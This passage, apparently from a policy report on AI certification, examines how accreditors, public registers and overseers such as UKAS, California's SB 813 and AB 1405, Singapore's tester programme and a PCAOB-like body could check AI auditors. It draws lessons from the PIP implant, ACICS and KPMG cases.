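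UKAS had its last full evaluation in November 2024. According to UKAS (2025), the 11 evaluators noted "a few minor areas for improvement". UKAS publishes the decision letter and a summary of the report. Its *International recognition and the global accreditation network* lists the next full evaluation for November 2028.

UKAS first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 a year after its own last full evaluation. UKAS reports another evaluation in January 2026, but it covered only biobanks, which store biological samples. Its peers may therefore not examine a completed AI accreditation until three years after the first one. By then, the earliest certificates BSI issued under that accreditation will have come up for renewal. European Accreditation can order an extraordinary evaluation sooner, as it did with Italy's accreditor in 2025, but only if someone notices a reason for one. It also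 authorises evaluators by type of work, such as testing or management system certification, and has no separate category for AI.

In the 2025 evaluations, peer evaluators recorded 106 failures to meet the requirements, or about six per evaluation. But European Accreditation reports 85 evaluations between 2021 and 2025 and only one suspension. Accreditors may fix their faults promptly, or they may hesitate to punish colleagues who will one day evaluate them. A test of accreditors like Edelman's study of TRUSTe might show which explanation is right, but nobody has published one.

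European accreditors mostly lack one common reason for leniency, the fear of losing clients to a competitor. European law gives each country a single national accreditor, which must be non-profit and must not compete with those of other countries. BSI therefore can't threaten to take its British business to an easier accreditor as readily as a developer can threaten to leave BSI. In the United States, however, several private accreditors operate side by side.

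The law requires the British government to monitor UKAS regularly and UKAS to undergo peer evaluation, according to the government's guidance, *Conformity assessment and accreditation*. A 2023 memorandum between UKAS and the Department for Business and Trade covers monitoring and appeals. The department also sponsors UKAS and recommends its services, so it has some interest in UKAS's reputation.

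### The international arrangement

A certificate is more useful to an exporter if foreign customers accept it. Until the end of 2025, two organisations handled international recognition, one for certifiers and one for laboratories. On 1 January 2026 they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which has members from 142 countries, as UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) reports. A single recognition arrangement replaces the previous two.

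Little has changed yet for the invoice agent's developer. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* tells certifiers that the old marks remain valid and no action is needed for now. The old marks should disappear on or after 1 January 2029.

Authorities in the European Economic Area are legally required to accept certificates backed by one another's accreditors, but since Brexit they have not had to accept those backed by Britain's. This may be one reason BSI has both Dutch and British accreditation.

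Global ACI evaluates the regional associations, including European Accreditation, whose re-evaluation was due to start in July 2026. The evaluators come from other regions' accreditors, so at the top level accreditors evaluate one another. European Accreditation, for example, has lent its own people for evaluations in Africa, the Americas and Asia.

The owner of a new scheme for training data or alignment could join this system instead of building a separate one, but would have to persuade an accreditor that the scheme's criteria are clear enough to audit. If the scheme certified models rather than management systems, its certifiers would work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditors might well reject a criterion such as "the model is aligned", because two competent certifiers could apply it and reach opposite results.

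### Public alternatives

Governments can also approve auditors directly, and several are starting to.

| Arrangement | Does anyone test the auditor's competence? | Can an auditor work without approval? | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS accreditation | Yes, partly by watching audits | Yes | Four years, with yearly checks |
| California's SB 813 | Yes, against criteria due by January 2028 | Yes | The law sets no term |
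| California's AB 1405 | No | Not for covered audits, from January 2029 | While the auditor pays a yearly fee and obeys the rules |
| Singapore's programme | Yes, for specific kinds of test | Yes | 12 months |
| EU notified bodies | Yes | Not for products that need an outside check | Until an authority restricts or withdraws it |

Under SB 813, one of two California laws in this area, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, those procedures must consider factors including misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers can pay designated auditors at market rates, but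 the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should give the criteria some technical substance, but it also lets the companies help decide who is fit to audit them, so the agency should publish the members of each group. The law already requires the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature.

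Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 unless they are on a public register. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's safety framework under SB 53 would probably qualify. Fairly Trained's certification probably would not, because no state law requires companies to follow its licensing rule. ISO/IEC 42001 audits are harder to classify, because a company can use the same controls to meet both the standard and the law.

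To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, with trade secrets removed. The statute, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces it, does not require the agency to assess the procedure's quality. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement, but customers may still read it as one.

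The rules of conduct are more useful. A registered auditor cannot examine its own work, take a job that would impair its independence, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant position at the developer in the previous 12 months. It must report any important gaps in the access it received, so it would have to disclose the kind of restriction that Anthropic placed on METR's evidence. It must also keep its records for ten years.

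The rule about future jobs became weaker as the bill advanced. An earlier version barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version applies only during the audit, when it bars individuals taking part from seeking or accepting a job with the developer. An engineer could therefore write a favourable report and ask the developer for work within days.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors cannot punish employees who do so.

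Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting the independence rules, and most of the rules on reports, if they follow their own profession's standards. The agency sends any violation it finds to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Accountants face stronger discipline than most AI auditors, which is a reason not to regulate them twice. But their standards were developed for financial accounts, and CalMatters' text does not guarantee that an accountant's report will list gaps in access in the same form as other auditors' reports, so a buyer comparing two audits may find such a section in only one.

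Designation under SB 813 includes a test of auditors' competence, but it is voluntary. AB 1405 makes registration mandatory without any such test. A certification scheme could close this gap itself by accepting only auditors who have both.

Virginia may go further and combine the two. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI verifiers and recommend a law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, predicts a bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan.

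### Singapore's testers and Europe's notified bodies

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government's media and technology regulator set up, launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

The AI Verify Foundation checks each firm's technical skill against published guidelines, such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also reviews the firm's track record, finances, capacity and declared business, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It recognises a firm only for specific kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at finding leaked data would not automatically get approval to test invoice agents.

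The programme's 12-month approvals and lack of fees are worth copying. Short approvals suit a field where methods change quickly, and charging no fees means the Foundation does not depend on the firms it judges. But the Foundation introduces accredited firms to possible customers, and a programme that promotes its members may be slow to expel one. None of its published criteria specifically addresses conflicts of interest between a tester and its client. The programme covers testing of applications, and a buyer would not learn from it how a developer trained the underlying model.

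The European Union has the longest experience of public approval. Its national authorities designate private firms, called notified bodies, to check risky products such as heart valves and lifts before sale. The AI Act extends this system to AI, but providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and AI inside products that already needed outside assessment, such as medical devices. No notified body certifies general-purpose models. In November 2025, BSI was being evaluated to become a notified body under the Act.

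### The breast implants that passed every audit

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland's auditors made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. They never examined PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants themselves. PIP's staff could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit and show the auditors a file describing the approved gel.

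In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a public letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The letter concerned saline implants, so it did not reveal the later fraud with silicone ones, but it was a reason to watch the company closely. PIP's purchase records were another missed warning, because the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010 French inspectors visited the factory after reports of ruptures and found the industrial silicone.

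The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, failed first. It said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess the quality system and the design file. The Court partly agreed, holding that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The authorities that designated notified bodies had also tolerated this way of working.

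In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years, and teams from several countries began to assess notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes unannounced audits compulsory, though only once every five years. Auditors must also test samples of the product.

After the reforms, fewer bodies met the stricter requirements and manufacturers faced long waits. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to as late as the end of 2028 so that hospitals would not run short of devices. AI already has few qualified auditors. If a scheme raises its requirements before it has trained more auditors, developers will wait for certificates or go without them.

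PIP's method of deceiving auditors would also work in a data audit. A developer could show the auditor an inventory of licensed books while training on a pirated library kept on another server. The developer's storage bills and token counts could reveal the deception, as PIP's invoices for silicone could have.

### A college accreditor that would not go away

In the United States, students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges accredited by a body that the Department of Education recognises. One such body, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), accredited more than 200 colleges, many of them for-profit. ACICS had a role like BSI's, and the Department had one like UKAS's.

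Corinthian Colleges was one of ACICS's clients. California's attorney general sued Corinthian in 2013 for misleading students about their job prospects, and a federal consumer agency sued it the following year. ACICS nevertheless kept Corinthian's campuses accredited until the company collapsed in 2015. The government later cancelled $5.8 billion of loans for 560,000 former students. Executives from for-profit colleges sat on the council that made ACICS's decisions, an arrangement much like peer evaluation.

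Again, the body closest to the client, ACICS, failed first, and the warning was public. But the Department then struggled to act. It withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016. In March 2018 a judge found that the Department had ignored relevant evidence and ordered it to reconsider. A new education secretary then restored recognition. In 2020 USA Today reported that Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited, appeared to have no students or teachers. The Department withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022, almost six years after its first decision.

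Part of the delay came from fair procedure and part from politics, since the outcome changed with the administration. A California agency that removed a well-connected AI auditor could face both kinds of delay. A scheme can at least prepare for the procedural kind by keeping a complete file and setting deadlines for each stage of an appeal.

The Department did have one good tool: it could give colleges 18 months to find a new accreditor. Without it, officials would have had to choose between tolerating ACICS and cutting off federal aid to students at colleges that had done nothing wrong. Six months would suit the clients of a failed AI certifier, because their products change so often. The new certifier should retest the riskiest systems first.

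### What an accreditor can do besides watching

Suppose a certifier has issued 200 certificates, ten of them wrongly. If the accreditor picks five files at random, it has a 23% chance of including any of the ten. With 20 files, the chance is 66%. Even then, it can detect the mistake only if the file contains evidence of it, and a careless auditor's file may look tidy.

Unannounced re-inspection solves the second problem. The accreditor would choose a certified company, arrive without warning and repeat part of the audit using the original evidence. For the invoice agent, it could retrieve the logs for one randomly chosen week and count the unapproved payments. The developer would have to agree to such visits when it applied for certification. It could still ask inspectors to sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the company's computers, but not to give advance notice.

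The result should then become public. UKAS publishes a summary of its own evaluation, but customers have no report to read on how well BSI did in its last UKAS assessment. Publication would let customers compare certifiers, and a certifier that did badly would have to explain itself to others besides its accreditor. Certifiers could object that readers will mistake a few paperwork errors for incompetence, so reports could separate errors that might have changed the certification decision from those that could not.

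Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful even if nobody re-inspects them, but the PIP implant case shows how unreliable liability can be. A German woman sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, over implants she had received in 2008, and Germany's highest civil court rejected her claim in 2017. In 2021, more than ten years after the fraud ended, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

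The main legal difficulty is that the people harmed often have no contract with the certifier. A songwriter whose work a certified developer had pirated would have none, and the insurance that ISO/IEC 42006 requires does not give her a right to sue. A scheme could give outsiders a contractual right to compensation, up to a fixed limit, if a certifier ignored clear evidence. A limit would leave some victims without full compensation, but unlimited liability might drive out insurers and the few competent certifiers.

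### An overseer like the PCAOB

The auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Transparency Coalition rightly cites this as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but Enron's shareholders had already lost their money. Rather than rely on reputation alone, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors.

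The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits and examine the working papers. It is funded mostly by a compulsory levy on listed companies, so the firms it inspects cannot withhold its budget. It publishes serious faults in individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality control private if the firm corrects them within a year. A body overseeing AI certifiers could use the same incentive to encourage them to correct their faults.

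Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figure fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

An audit opinion can be right even if the auditor did too little work to justify it, so these rates don't mean that four in ten companies published false accounts. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate the problem across all audits and partly reflect which audits it picks each year. Still, financial auditors are licensed, use methods developed over a century, and know that their work may be inspected. If they fall short this often, AI auditors would probably not do better in their first years, and without inspections nobody would know how often they fell short.

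Inspectors can leak which files they plan to check. Between 2015 and 2017, people who had moved from the PCAOB to the accounting firm KPMG, or hoped to, helped KPMG find out which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revised the files for those audits. The firm paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. A body that oversees AI certifiers will recruit from an even smaller group of people, so it should choose the files to check on the day of each visit, leaving little time for a leak.

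The PCAOB is also politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises it. The provision broke Senate rules, and Congress left it out of the final law that July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and several new members to the PCAOB. Supporters of abolition argued that the SEC could do the same work without a second bureaucracy. They may be right about the cost, but inspections depend on experienced staff, who could leave during a reorganisation.

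An overseer of AI auditors would be smaller, and with so few frontier developers it could re-inspect part of every audit. It would not have to develop its own alignment tests, because it would be checking whether the auditor had enough evidence for the report's claims. A report that called an agent "safe" after 3,000 clean tests would fail, but one that gave the number of tests and their limits could pass, even if the agent later made a mistake.

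### Who checks the last checker?

If UKAS must check BSI and foreign accreditors must check UKAS, somebody should presumably check the foreign accreditors too, but no scheme can pay for an endless series of inspectors.

Adding levels of oversight helps less when the higher levels rely on the first level's report. Suppose each of four levels can detect half of all undeserved certificates. If each gathers its own evidence, only one in 16 gets past all four. But if only the first examines the developer and the other three read its report, a convincing false report may get past all of them, leaving half of the undeserved certificates undetected. For example, TÜV Rheinland's supervisors could have read its files on PIP for years without learning what was in the implants.

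The number of levels of oversight matters less than whether someone has evidence that the people being checked do not control. In the PIP case, this evidence came from doctors who reported ruptures, and in the ACICS case from prosecutors and a newspaper. They were all outside the chain of oversight and did not need better judgment than the accreditors. For an AI scheme, the equivalents are incident reports from customers, canaries planted by publishers, complaints from data workers and warnings from staff. The scheme should require accreditors to collect these, compare them with each certifier's findings and explain publicly how they handled any conflict.

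The formal chain of oversight has to end somewhere, and a public authority is a better end point than a group of peers who review one another. Courts can overturn its decisions, legislators can question its officials, and voters can replace those legislators. But this accountability doesn't guarantee competence. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, while the Department of Education, with similar legal authority over ACICS, took nearly six years to finish withdrawing its recognition. A public authority can also have the strongest reason to hide a failure, for example if it approved the certifier that failed.

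The overseer, as the last checker, should therefore have to publish enough for others to catch its mistakes. A university group could then take the overseer's report on the invoice agent's audit, request the same week of logs under a confidentiality agreement, and recount the payments. If the group got a different number, the overseer would have to respond to the discrepancy, even though the university has no formal authority over it.
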